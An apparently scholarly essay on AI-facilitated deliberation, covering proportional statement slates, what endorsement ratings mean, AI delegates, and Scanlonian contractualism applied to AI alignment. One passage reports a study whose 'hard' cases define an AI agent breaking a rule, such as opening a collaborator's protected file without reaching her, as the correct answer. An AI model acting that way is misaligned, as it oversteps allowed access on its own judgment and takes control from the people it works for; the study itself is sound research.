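The guarantee weakens by a bounded amount when the answers are imperfect. The bound assumes that no predicted rating is off by more than β points, and that the generative query returns a statement with at least a fraction γ of the supporters the best one would have, who may rate it up to δ points lower. It also allows the model to behave as if it had only a fraction μ of the allowed words, since GPT-4o often wrote less than its limit. A group can then have a valid complaint only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the size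 that proportionality requires, and if all its members rate the rival statement at or above a common level that is more than 2β + δ points higher than any member's rating of the statement assigned to her.

For instance, if β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, the group has to be about 39 per cent larger than usual, and each member has to gain more than two points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm could reduce the loss in rating points, and that none could do much better on group size.

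The guarantee weakens quickly as errors grow. On a scale from 1 to 6, if errors can reach two points, it covers only people who would rate the rival statement 6 and their own statement 1. If errors can reach three points, it covers no one. β is the largest error for any person and any statement, so it can be high even when the average error is small.

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) is the working version, built on GPT-4o. It needs only some text from each person, whereas the system in the pilots needed a survey. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity medicine, and on 41 people's comments from a Polis consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with four other ways of writing a slate. The first gave GPT-4o only the topic, and the second gave it everyone's texts in a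 single prompt. The third grouped similar people and wrote one statement for each group. The fourth was PROSE with five statements of any length, as in the original method.

Each cell gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people were predicted to give their matched statement, followed by the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation.

| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | Obesity | Bowling Green |
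| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| One prompt, all texts | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| One prompt, topic only | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE came first everywhere, and the version with five statements did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long. On the obesity reviews, however, PROSE's lead in average rating over two of the methods was not statistically significant, and one of those methods was given no reviews. Every PROSE slate had some violations, so by these ratings none met the exact condition.

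No people rated these slates. Instead, a second GPT-4o procedure rated them after reasoning step by step. Boehmer and colleagues kept this procedure separate from the one inside PROSE so that the system would not be evaluated with its own scores. They report that the two sets of scores correlated rather weakly, which supports their claim of independence but also means that at least one of the two procedures is a poor guide to what the reviewers would have said.

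### Auditing summaries and testing breadth

The same theory can check a summary produced by another method. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a test in which a summarisation method from 1990 picked ten statements from a larger collection. The researchers used text embeddings to estimate which statements each statement's author would approve of, then calculated a voting budget for each author. An equal share would be k/n, so a lower budget marks someone the summary may have neglected. Low budgets pointed to people who wanted better traffic flow or better internet and cable television. The researchers' hand-assigned labels confirmed that the summary mostly left these subjects out, though some of the estimated approvals looked wrong.

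*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares slates of model-written bridging statements with the press releases of six parties on twelve legislative projects. Simulated lawmakers judge both, and the score is the share of clusters of lawmakers that a text covers. This measures breadth rather than proportionality, because a cluster of three lawmakers counts as much as a cluster of thirty. Press releases are also a weak baseline, since parties write them to promote their own positions.

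Fish and colleagues prompt the model to write a statement that the least satisfied member of a cluster can accept. Blair and Larson question this approach and argue that their word-by-word method is easier to verify than such an instruction. On this view, a slate could be fair between groups while its statements neglected people within them, and balanced justified representation would detect this only if enough of the neglected people agreed on an alternative.

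### Representation without agreement

In the six-person example, people rate the statements assigned to them 5.83 on average. Nobody assigned to P rates Q above 1, and nobody assigned to Q rates P above 2. The slate of P and Q represents all six people, but each half rejects the other's statement. The slate leaves out R, the only statement that all six rate 4.

The longer the slate, the less agreement the algorithm needs. With a slate of one, n/k is 6, so the algorithm works like the maximin rule and returns R. With a slate of six, each person gets a favourite statement, and nobody has to agree with anyone else. A longer slate therefore makes it easier to reach a high share of people who feel represented, but that share is weaker evidence of what they have in common.

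Balanced justified representation does not require a consensus, even for a slate of one. P alone would satisfy it, although half the group rejects P. A complaint would need all six people to rate P below some level that a rival reaches, but three of them give P the top rating. R wins because of how the algorithm searches. The proportional veto core also protects groups in proportion to their size, but it does so by letting them block a single shared choice.

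Fish and colleagues wanted specific statements, so they rejected a definition under which a person's claim could be spread over several statements, because it would lead to vague, inoffensive texts that reveal little about how opinion is distributed. In the resulting abortion slate, three statements clearly favour abortion rights, one clearly opposes abortion, and one expresses discomfort with it but would allow it in cases of special hardship. Participants rated how well a statement captured their own view, so the ratings do not measure their willingness to live under someone else's.

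The people a slate represents may still agree with one another, as the chatbot pilot suggests. The evidence would be how they rated the other groups' statements, and even in the pilot those ratings were mixed. People often rated the four statements about privacy and control quite differently, and each group clearly preferred its own.

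## What an endorsement rating measures

Someone who rates a group statement 6 out of 7 could hold any of several attitudes toward it. Suppose Dee, who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote, gives a 6 to a revised statement that mentions her objection and recommends local trials.

| What the 6 expresses | What Dee might be thinking |
| --- | --- |
| Belief in the content | "I hold this view myself." |
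| Approval of a fair summary | "It gets everyone's position right, including mine." |
| Approval of the procedure | "I lost, but we all had a proper say." |
| Liking for clear prose | "This is well put." |
| Politeness, or effort already spent | "We've worked on this for a quarter of an hour. I can't give it a 2." |

If the 6 expresses belief, Dee accepts what the statement recommends. If it expresses approval of the summary, she may still oppose the trials.

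### What the experiments control for

The 2024 Habermas Machine study asked people whether they personally agreed with a statement, which prompts them to report what they believe. One result suggests that many of them did. The more strongly someone endorsed the final statement, the more their own position afterwards reflected the positions the rest of the group had started from. Ratings given out of courtesy would be unlikely to predict that.

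After each round, Tessler and colleagues also asked which text best expressed the participant's current view. Participants chose the group statement in 66.6 per cent of cases and their own opinion in 33.3 per cent. Yet in 60.3 per cent of cases they said their view had not changed. So in at least 26.9 per cent of cases, participants who reported no change of view thought the group statement expressed that view better than their own text did. They may have agreed with everything in the statement, or they may have admired the writing, since they had only five minutes to write their own paragraph.

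Rating quality separately and adjusting for length both help control for how appealing the prose is. But the machine scored higher than the human mediators on quality as well as agreement, and two ratings from the same person cannot show how far one influenced the other.

A separate set of 155 raters, who had not taken part in the groups, judged the machine's statements better than the mediators' at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Fairness as a summary therefore probably doesn't explain the machine's lead, though a sample of this size could miss a small difference.

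The experiment that withheld critiques from the machine addresses whether the effort participants had already spent affected their ratings. Politeness should also have had little effect, because participants rated the texts in private and knew that an algorithm had written them.

The study doesn't separate agreement with a text from approval of the procedure, which Tessler and colleagues describe as a form of "settled disagreement". In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked about satisfaction and fairness separately. Their 746 US participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget among priorities in AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants were more satisfied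 when they spoke for themselves than when an agent spoke for them, but they rated the two procedures about equally fair, a difference that a single question would have hidden.

The size of the result also depended on the question asked. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, based on a standard questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Their effect sizes imply 58 per cent when participants compared the three processes at the end, and 40 per cent for ratings given along the way. People who tended to give socially desirable answers were also more satisfied with every process.

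A tendency that raises the rating of every text cancels out when researchers compare two texts but remains in the score of each. The Habermas Machine's controls mostly concern comparisons, such as machine against mediator or revised against unrevised. They give good grounds for thinking that people liked one text better than another, but much weaker grounds for taking "80 per cent agreed" to mean that 80 per cent accept what the text proposes.

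### Ratings that a model predicts

All of those ratings came from people. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes what these systems collect as a "will matrix", which can be pictured as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. On Polis and Remesh, voters fill in part of the table, while in the Habermas Machine's simulated election the reward model fills in all of it.

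Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about what "the people" want apart from some procedure for finding out. They would use these outputs to guide a public's understanding of itself, never to make binding decisions. If they are right, researchers can check an inferred collective will only against the result of another procedure, whereas they can check a predicted rating by asking the person.

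Fish and colleagues' predictions for individuals had an average error of 0.93 on a seven-level scale, roughly the distance between neighbouring answers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a much larger test, in which five language models wrote 750 summaries of 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then gave a summary four ratings from 1 to 5, for how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

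The researchers then gave language models each person's opinion and asked them to predict that person's ratings. The correlation between predicted and real ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four counts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A small model that the researchers trained on 3,600 of the human responses averaged a correlation of about 0.48 on the remaining responses, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 means that the predictions account for only about 23 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

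The trained judge was better at ranking the five summarising models, where its overall order had a correlation of 0.70 with the human order. Five models make a small test, but the improvement is expected because individual errors tend to cancel out in averages. A system can therefore predict fairly well which of two drafts a group will prefer and still be unreliable at predicting whether Dee accepts either.

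*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) counts an agent as representing someone if the agent's behaviour leads the decision procedure to the same outcome as the person's own would. That standard suits a designer who cares about which draft wins. But if four people in a group of five favour the same draft, almost any prediction for the fifth leaves the outcome unchanged, so an agent could meet the standard while badly mispredicting that person's views.

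Errors that repeatedly fall on the same people do not cancel out. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's answers with those of "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular individual would. The twins had extensive data about each person and demographic details, yet their accuracy differed systematically between demographic groups.

Simulated people also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. The human rate ranged from 24 to 57 per cent depending on how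 Shao scored silence and final answers, partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted anything. The gap may be a different size in political disputes, since the Wason task has a right answer. Even so, an election among predicted voters could easily show more agreement than the real voters would reach.

### Minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a trained judge to score summaries by 18 language models. The judge estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. On the tariff question, opinions from people who thought their views differed from those of most Americans scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On the question of how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02.

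The researchers also picked out unusual opinions automatically. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001. Every model showed the gap. It is small in absolute terms, but it is about half the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The two methods of finding minorities overlapped by less than 10 per cent, so an organiser who used only one would miss most of the people the other found. Many who said they were in a minority held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, for instance by saying that they needed more data. The automatic method found people with unusual reasons, such as one who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Most of them did not see themselves as unusual.

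The scores are also predictions, and they correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings of how well a summary reflected their perspective. The judge may be less accurate for hesitant or unusual opinions, which resemble fewer of its training examples. The random groups rule out group size as the explanation, but they don't show whether the summaries neglect minorities or the judge mispredicts their ratings. The researchers could find out by asking the people who wrote those opinions to rate the summaries.

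The paper's abstract also warns that summaries are sensitive to the order in which the model reads the opinions, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats this as a finding. The first paper's own test does not support it. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent pattern in whether those near the beginning or end were better represented. Order may still matter in other ways, because shuffling the list could change a summary without favouring any position in the list, and the test would not necessarily detect that.

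### Delegates that endorse on someone's behalf

On the public platform *Habermolt*, AI agents supply the opinions, the drafts and the votes. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views in a memory file. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner from the rankings. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update them, so some of the rankings behind a winner include positions that no person or agent chose.

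The user never has to endorse the result. She can read, edit or withdraw anything her agent has submitted, and a weekly email shows her one action by her agent that may misrepresent her. Of the 91 people whose platform-hosted agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been content or may never have looked, so a system that treated their silence as agreement would be assuming consent they had not given.

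The underlying models seem to have shaped the agents' opinions considerably. Opinions within a deliberation were more alike when agents wrote them from memory (average similarity 0.745) than when they wrote them after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same few words. Agents with longer memory files did not write more distinctive opinions.

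The study compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations to test whether the winning statements represented the users. Two language models judged, from each user's profile and opinion, whether a statement suited that user better than a plain summary-style baseline. The users themselves rated none of the statements. The platform's own method won 62 per cent of the comparisons according to one judge and 93 per cent according to the other. Statements that a single model wrote when told to be specific won 26 and 87 per cent, respectively. Both judges assessed the same texts for the same people, so at least one was badly wrong about what those people would prefer.

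When Anthis and colleagues asked participants about the agents that represented them, participants generally agreed that their agent had stated their opinions accurately, but this explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". Participants' preferred budgets also shifted, by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent did. An agent that reported the interview perfectly would therefore have argued for a budget its user no longer quite wanted.

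In about 5,900 simulated discussions, the same team found that agents had more influence on the final budget when they spoke later, and when they were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four rival models. Neither advantage is related to what the represented person thinks.

### A reason, an alternative and a stake

A rating would be better evidence of acceptance if it came with a reason. The Habermas Machine collects critiques of the first winning statement but no reasons for the final ratings. A follow-up question could establish whether Dee thinks the text states her own view, reports the group's views fairly, or is only a result she will go along with. The 4,500 raters answered separate questions about whether a summary reflected their perspective and whether policymakers should use it, which is a step in this direction.

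Dee's answer also depends on the alternatives she has in mind. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 deliberations in which simulated people's agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round. When the team made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, outcomes varied more and dissatisfaction became a real possibility. Rankings already make people compare texts, but usually only texts by the same drafter. Dee could also rank the group statement against keeping the voting age at 18 and against the best text its opponents could write.

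Finally, the rating should record what the person stands to gain or lose. Dee is an adult whose own right to vote is not in question, so she gives up very little by rating the text 6. A 16-year-old who works and pays tax might also rate it 6 while giving up the chance to vote in the next general election. Averages and rankings give the two ratings equal weight. An organiser who asked how the proposal would affect each person could separately report the ratings of those with the most to lose.

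Dee might then explain that she gives the text a 6 because it reports her objection fairly, that she would still rather keep the voting age at 18, and that the change would hardly affect her. An organiser could count this as approval of the text as a summary, but not as support for local trials.

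## Endorsement compared with what no one could reasonably reject

An organiser who finds that 95 per cent of a group agree with a statement may want to claim that everyone could accept it. Scanlon's contractualism gives that claim a precise form, namely that no one could reasonably reject the statement. The argument from the ratings to that conclusion goes like this:

1. The people who rated the statement did so sincerely and understood it.
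2. The people who rated it are the people it affects.
3. People endorse a statement only if they have no strong reason to reject it.
4. Therefore a widely endorsed statement is one that no one could reasonably reject.

If the three premises were true of every person, and every person endorsed the statement, the conclusion would follow. But Scanlon's test is about what people could reasonably reject, and the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, gives two reasons why it is not about what they do or could accept. First, people disagree so much about morality that there may be no principles they would all accept at once. Second, some self-sacrificing people would accept terms that are very bad for them because those terms help others, so a test based on acceptance would make it right to treat them badly.

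### Understanding the statement and being affected by it

Dee's 6 could be sincere and still not show that she accepted what the text proposed. It is also hard to understand a proposal well enough to apply Scanlon's test, which asks people to compare the lives they would lead under rival principles. Someone may understand every word of "new housing should go near railway stations", but she can't make that comparison unless she knows whether her own street would be chosen. A fifteen-minute session gives her little chance to find out.

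The second premise fails whenever a statement affects people outside the group, as when a group of adults considers a voting-age rule that affects 16-year-olds. It can also fail when the group is drawn at random from the whole population. If a rule burdens 5 per cent of the population, a group of five will include none of those people about 77 per cent of the time.

A large group doesn't help if its members fail to notice the harm. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if most of the annotators whose judgements are used to train a language model are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, the model will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it.

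### A grave burden on a few

The third premise is easiest to examine in a fictional town, where 1,000 households need protection from a river and the council has two plans. An embankment would keep 950 homes dry by diverting floodwater into the other 50 every few years. A wall would protect every home but cost each household £200 a year. The 950 households rate the embankment 6 out of 7 and the other 50 rate it 1, so it averages 5.75 and 95 per cent agree with it. The wall gets a 5 from 800 households and a 3 from the 200 that could afford the fee but would rather not pay it. It averages 4.6 with 80 per cent agreement, so the embankment wins on both measures.

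The 50 households have an overwhelming reason to reject the diversion, and they said so by giving it a 1. The third premise holds for each of them. The argument fails at its last step, from "widely endorsed" to "no one could reasonably reject". The worst complaint against the wall is a fee of £200 a year, and the worst against the diversion is a home that floods repeatedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, a reasonable person withdraws an objection on seeing that every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else. The households that resent the fee should therefore withdraw their objection, while those facing floods need not. This assumes that 200 modest complaints about money don't add up to one about flooding, and Scanlon still holds something like that view for burdens as unequal as these.

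The result changes if the council votes first and then draws lots for which 50 homes will flood. Each household now faces a 5 per cent risk, and all 1,000 might think the saving worth it. Endorsement would then rise to 100 per cent, although 50 homes would still flood.

Contractualists disagree about this kind of case. Suikkanen contrasts *ex ante* versions of the theory, in which people object to their prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, with *ex post* versions, in which they object to what actually happens to them. Scanlon's example was a policy of forcing a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments for the benefit of everyone else. Suikkanen supposes that each person has a 0.999 chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.001 chance of a harm worth −1,000, so the expected value is 99.9 − 1 = 98.9. Everyone might accept those prospects, but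 the victims seem to have good grounds for rejecting the policy.

The philosopher Johann Frick describes a case that points the other way. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. One would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 0.999 chance of being unharmed and a 0.001 chance of dying, so about a thousand would die. On the *ex post* view, a death is the gravest complaint, so the doctors should choose the vaccine that paralyses. Most people find that hard to believe. Nobody has found a version of the reasonable-rejection test that handles both cases to general satisfaction, so even unanimous endorsement by well-informed people does not settle whether the unlucky could reasonably reject the policy. The level of endorsement also depends on timing, since a survey before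 the draw would find 100 per cent support and one after it might find 95.

### One spiteful refusal

Suppose the 200 households come to see the fee as fair and support the wall. Only Greg refuses. He can afford the £200 and his home would be safer, but the wall would also protect his former business partner, and he would rather see that man flooded. That wish is not a personal burden Greg can complain of, so nobody has a reasonable objection to the wall.

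With 99.9 per cent support, the wall passes any ordinary threshold, but it fails if the organiser demands unanimity, which is the obvious way to protect the 50 households in the first case. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. If each household independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing any given proposal, however fair, a town of 1,000 households would unanimously support a fair proposal only about 37 per cent of the time.

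The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has for decades made decisions by "rough consensus" instead of voting or requiring unanimity. A working group's chair may declare rough consensus if the group has truly considered an objection and has either answered it or decided that it isn't serious enough to stop the work. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that requiring unanimity would let one intransigent person who keeps saying "No!" stop everything.

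An organiser can't identify a Greg from his rating, or even from the fact that he would gain nothing by getting his way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as 90 per cent of people keep off it. Under one rule, only members of a privileged racial minority may walk on the grass. Someone outside that minority might prefer a rule that keeps everybody off, even though she would gain nothing from it. On the ballot she looks like Greg, since both would deny other people a benefit at no gain to themselves. She differs from Greg only in her reason, which is that the first rule treats race as a ground for privilege, and that is a reasonable objection.

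### Thresholds and vetoes

An organiser could look for a rule that handles both cases. One candidate is a veto for any minority of, say, 5 per cent. The table adds an organiser who requires 90 per cent support and a version of the diversion that floods a single home. The last column compares the most serious complaint against each plan with the most serious complaint against the alternative.

| Plan | Households for and against | 90 per cent threshold | Unanimity | Veto for any 5 per cent | Gravest complaints compared |
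| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion that floods 50 homes | 950 to 50 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Diversion that floods one home | 999 to 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Wall, with Greg opposed | 999 to 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Wall, with 200 households unwilling to pay | 800 to 200 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The two middle rows show why changing the threshold won't help. Each plan has 999 supporters and one opponent, who could rate the plan 1 in both cases. Any rule that only counts supporters must treat the plans alike, though one ruins its opponent's home and the other merely annoys its opponent. Rules that use rankings, including the proportional veto core, must also treat them alike if 999 households rank the plan first and one ranks it last in both cases. A minority veto protects people according to how many of them share a burden,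 but reasonable rejection depends mainly on how heavy the burden is for each person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different kind of veto. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Applying Scanlon's view, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider letting copyright holders block the majority's preference, because respecting people includes taking seriously their claims to their own work. This veto depends on the kind of claim, so it would protect a single author as well as ten thousand. But the rule's designers, rather than the voters, must then judge which claims are reasonable grounds for a veto, and an author with a valid claim can still refuse out of spite.

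### Accepting bad terms

Now suppose the 50 households are tenants whose street has flooded for twenty years while the council ignored their letters. The council offers them free sandbags along with the diversion. They have never imagined that anyone would build a wall for them, so they sincerely rate the diversion 5. All 1,000 households now endorse it, so it passes the 90 per cent threshold and the test of unanimity, and no minority uses its veto. Water still comes into 50 homes, and a wall would still prevent it for £200 a household.

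The third premise is false here. The tenants have a strong reason to reject the diversion, but they endorse it because they compare it with the life they expect, not the one they could have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point that oppressive social norms can lead people to prefer things that are against their own interests. Treating such preferences as decisive would count the effects of past unfairness as evidence that the present arrangement is fair.

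Resnick describes a milder version in working groups. A minority still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed, but its members run out of energy and tell the others to do what they want. A chair looking for agreement will think he has found it. Resnick calls this capitulation and says the group still has to answer the objection, sometimes even when those who raised it no longer wish to discuss it. He has the same complaint about horse-trading, in which two sides each drop their objections to the other's proposal, leaving two problems unsolved where there might have been one.

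Scanlon's test allows the council to set aside what the tenants say, since it counts reasons that nobody has voiced. But an official could abuse this to overrule people whose opinions he finds inconvenient, and a self-sacrificing person may know exactly what she is giving up. The council could first tell the tenants that a wall is affordable and ask them again. If they still preferred the diversion, the council would have much less reason to discount their answer.

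### Endorsement as fallible evidence

Ratings still have some value in these cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a standard of rightness from the procedure that people use to meet it. On this view, an organiser can accept Scanlon's standard and still collect endorsement ratings, as long as she treats them as information about what matters, not as what matters in itself. If the council sorted the original ratings by street, it would see that all the 1s came from one place and would know where to ask questions. If the 50 households gave high ratings after learning about the wall, that would be good evidence that they could live with the diversion. High ratings from the other 950 households are almost no evidence of that.

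Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this thinking to AI in what they call contractualist alignment. An AI system would follow standards that the people it affects had negotiated for its role, rather than try to maximise the satisfaction of everybody's combined preferences. A self-driving car would keep to the rules of the road and an assistant would avoid harming third parties, while each served its users in other respects. They argue that people who disagree about how to rank every outcome can still agree on such requirements. They use "contractualist" broadly, to include theories in which self-interested parties bargain for mutual benefit, but lean towards a stronger condition, that developers justify a system's standards to each person with a stake in it, "on grounds that none can reasonably reject".

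If the people concerned can't agree, one proposal is to use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Its proponents also point out that many AI systems have little effect on anyone but the user, so disagreement about them only means losing the gains that cooperation would have brought. Hypothetical agreement would matter most in the dangerous cases, where one person's system seriously harms others, and those cases would also have the least actual consent to support it.

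Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, explain how a system might estimate such agreements. Their ideal is the contract that the affected parties would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can compute that, they propose less demanding approximations. A system could bring the affected people together to negotiate, simulate the negotiation, imagine what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or apply a rule that worked in similar cases. It would put in more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. By this reasoning, a quick rating exercise is defensible for a low-stakes question but a poor approximation for the flood plans.

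To show how this could work, Levine and colleagues measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by multiplying each person's gain over what she would have without an agreement:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

The system then picks the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the cost of using it. Suppose applying a rule has an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, while simulating a negotiation has an expected benefit of 12 and a cost of 5. The rule is better, with a net benefit of 9 compared with 7. If the benefits were ten times larger and the costs the same, the simulation would be better, with 115 compared with 99.

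This is the Nash welfare rule applied to gains over a baseline instead of ratings, so an arrangement scores zero if anyone gains nothing from it. Bargaining theorists exclude arrangements in which anyone loses, because multiplying two losses would give a positive number. The rule strongly protects anyone whom the baseline treats well, but it only weakly protects the tenants, because their street floods anyway and free sandbags count as a gain for them.

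The baseline, meaning what each person gets without an agreement, can change how the benefits are divided. Suppose Ines and Jonas can share £100 if they agree, but otherwise Ines gets nothing and Jonas gets £60. The product of their gains is highest when they split the extra £40 equally, which gives Ines £20 and Jonas £80. If neither had anything to fall back on, they would get £50 each, so Ines receives less because she has worse options. Under Scanlon's test, she could ask whether Jonas's £60 is a reason for her to accept that. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume mutual benefit is the goal, and that a solution nobody could reasonably reject is another possible goal.

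They also tested whether language models can trade off computation against accuracy. After developing their prompts on 130 cases, they used 240 new ones in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a rule, such as opening a research collaborator's protected file when she cannot be reached. Following the rule was the right answer in the easy half of the cases, but in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Models told to choose a method first used an intermediate amount of computation and were mostly accurate, with the clearest gain for the smallest model.

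This is evidence that prompts can steer how much reasoning a model does, but it is weak evidence of whether real people would find the resulting agreements acceptable. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers, which they defined by the same mutual benefit that the negotiating models were told to maximise. No affected person judged the outcomes. Everyone gains in the hard cases, so none of them resembles a rule that sacrifices 5 per cent of a town.

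### Modelling reasonable rejection directly

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues build the comparison of complaints into a formal system. In their worked example, a household AI agent knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another, perhaps his partner. The smoker values his privacy in the matter at 3, and the partner values her autonomy, which knowing would increase, at 2. Both values meet the threshold of 2 for moral relevance, so the system constructs an argument for each person. The privacy argument is stronger and defeats the other, so the agent keeps quiet. If the smoker had consented to the disclosure, his argument would have dropped out.

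They also explain why they don't look for conclusions that follow from everyone's own point of view. Suppose a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong argument for swerving, and the car's owner has a weak one against it. A method that accepts only what both viewpoints support may accept neither action, which is the same problem unanimity has. Comparing the strengths of the two arguments gives the obvious answer, which is to swerve.

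The model would also get the two middle rows of the flood table right if people rated their objections honestly. A household whose home will flood might rate its objection at 9, and Greg's wish to harm his neighbour doesn't correspond to any value of his own that the wall violates. But Greg could claim that the fee violates his autonomy and rate that at 10, while the resigned tenants might rate their objection at 2. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the weights, and that the link between a stronger argument and a reasonable rejection "remains informal". They expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context. That would stop Greg, but it would leave the decision to the designers. Their model also judges one action at a time, whereas a contractualist has to compare several possible principles.

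A simpler method is to ask a language model what people could reasonably reject. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a study of the tendency to prefer harm through inaction, includes a prompt that tells the model to reason as a Scanlonian contractualist. The model must consider those who would bear the costs of acting and those who would bear the costs of not acting, then choose the option "whose grounds are least reasonably rejectable overall". The prompt also tells the model not to appeal directly to total welfare, which would be the most obvious shortcut. But the prompt gives no weights and no one is consulted, so the model has to come up with the complaints and judge their strength itself. It also always picks an option, even when every option is open to a reasonable objection.

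### Questions for a system that tests rejection

In Suikkanen's formulation, people can reasonably reject a set of principles if there is an alternative to which no one has an equally serious personal objection. A system built on that test would collect complaints where current systems collect ratings, and would put questions like these to each participant:

1. If everyone followed this proposal, what is the worst thing you would have to bear, and how likely is it?
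2. What would you have to bear under each alternative, including those you think nobody would ever adopt?
3. Would anyone else in your position have the same complaint?
4. Now that you have read the gravest complaint against each alternative, do you still object?

In the flood town, Greg would struggle to answer the first question honestly. The second would alert the tenants to the wall. At the fourth question, the households unwilling to pay would read about the flooded homes and could withdraw their objection. In the Habermas Machine's critique stage, members aren't asked what they would have to bear or shown the complaints against other drafts.

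Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then ask for reasons, which separates unappealing choices from unacceptable ones. He advises against asking "Is everyone OK with choice A?" because it invites people to say that they would have preferred something else. But he doesn't consider a lack of objections enough, since a proposal met with complete apathy has no useful consensus behind it.

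Advocates could write the complaints for positions that no participant occupies, such as that of a future tenant in the flooded street. A model could also write them if the organiser clearly marked them as guesses.

Someone must then compare the complaints. In the Internet Engineering Task Force, the chair does this and must give the objector a reasoned explanation, and anyone can appeal the decision. If a language model compared the complaints, participants would need at least a reasoned explanation and a right of appeal. Scanlon allows that facts about reasons, as far as anyone can tell, are not fully determinate, so some comparisons may have no answer. To be accurate, a system would sometimes have to report that it can't rank the complaints against two proposals.

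A statement that passed this test could also be unpopular. Scanlon concedes that weighing everyone's reasons against one another tends to produce very demanding principles. Elizabeth Ashford argues that, in the world as it is, such weighing leads to an extremely demanding duty to help people in need. A comfortable group might give that duty an average rating of 2 because of what they would have to give up. Scanlon treats this demandingness as a problem for his theory that might call for revising either the theory or people's beliefs about what they owe. Resnick accepts that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus.

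## Agreement through vague wording

People can sign the same text while agreeing to different things. Suppose the drafter in the voting-age session writes: "Any change should be gradual and should wait until young people are ready." Amir, who wants votes at 16, thinks 16-year-olds with jobs are ready now, while Dee, who wants to keep the age at 18, thinks people become ready at 18. Both rate the statement 6, and the organiser records an agreement.

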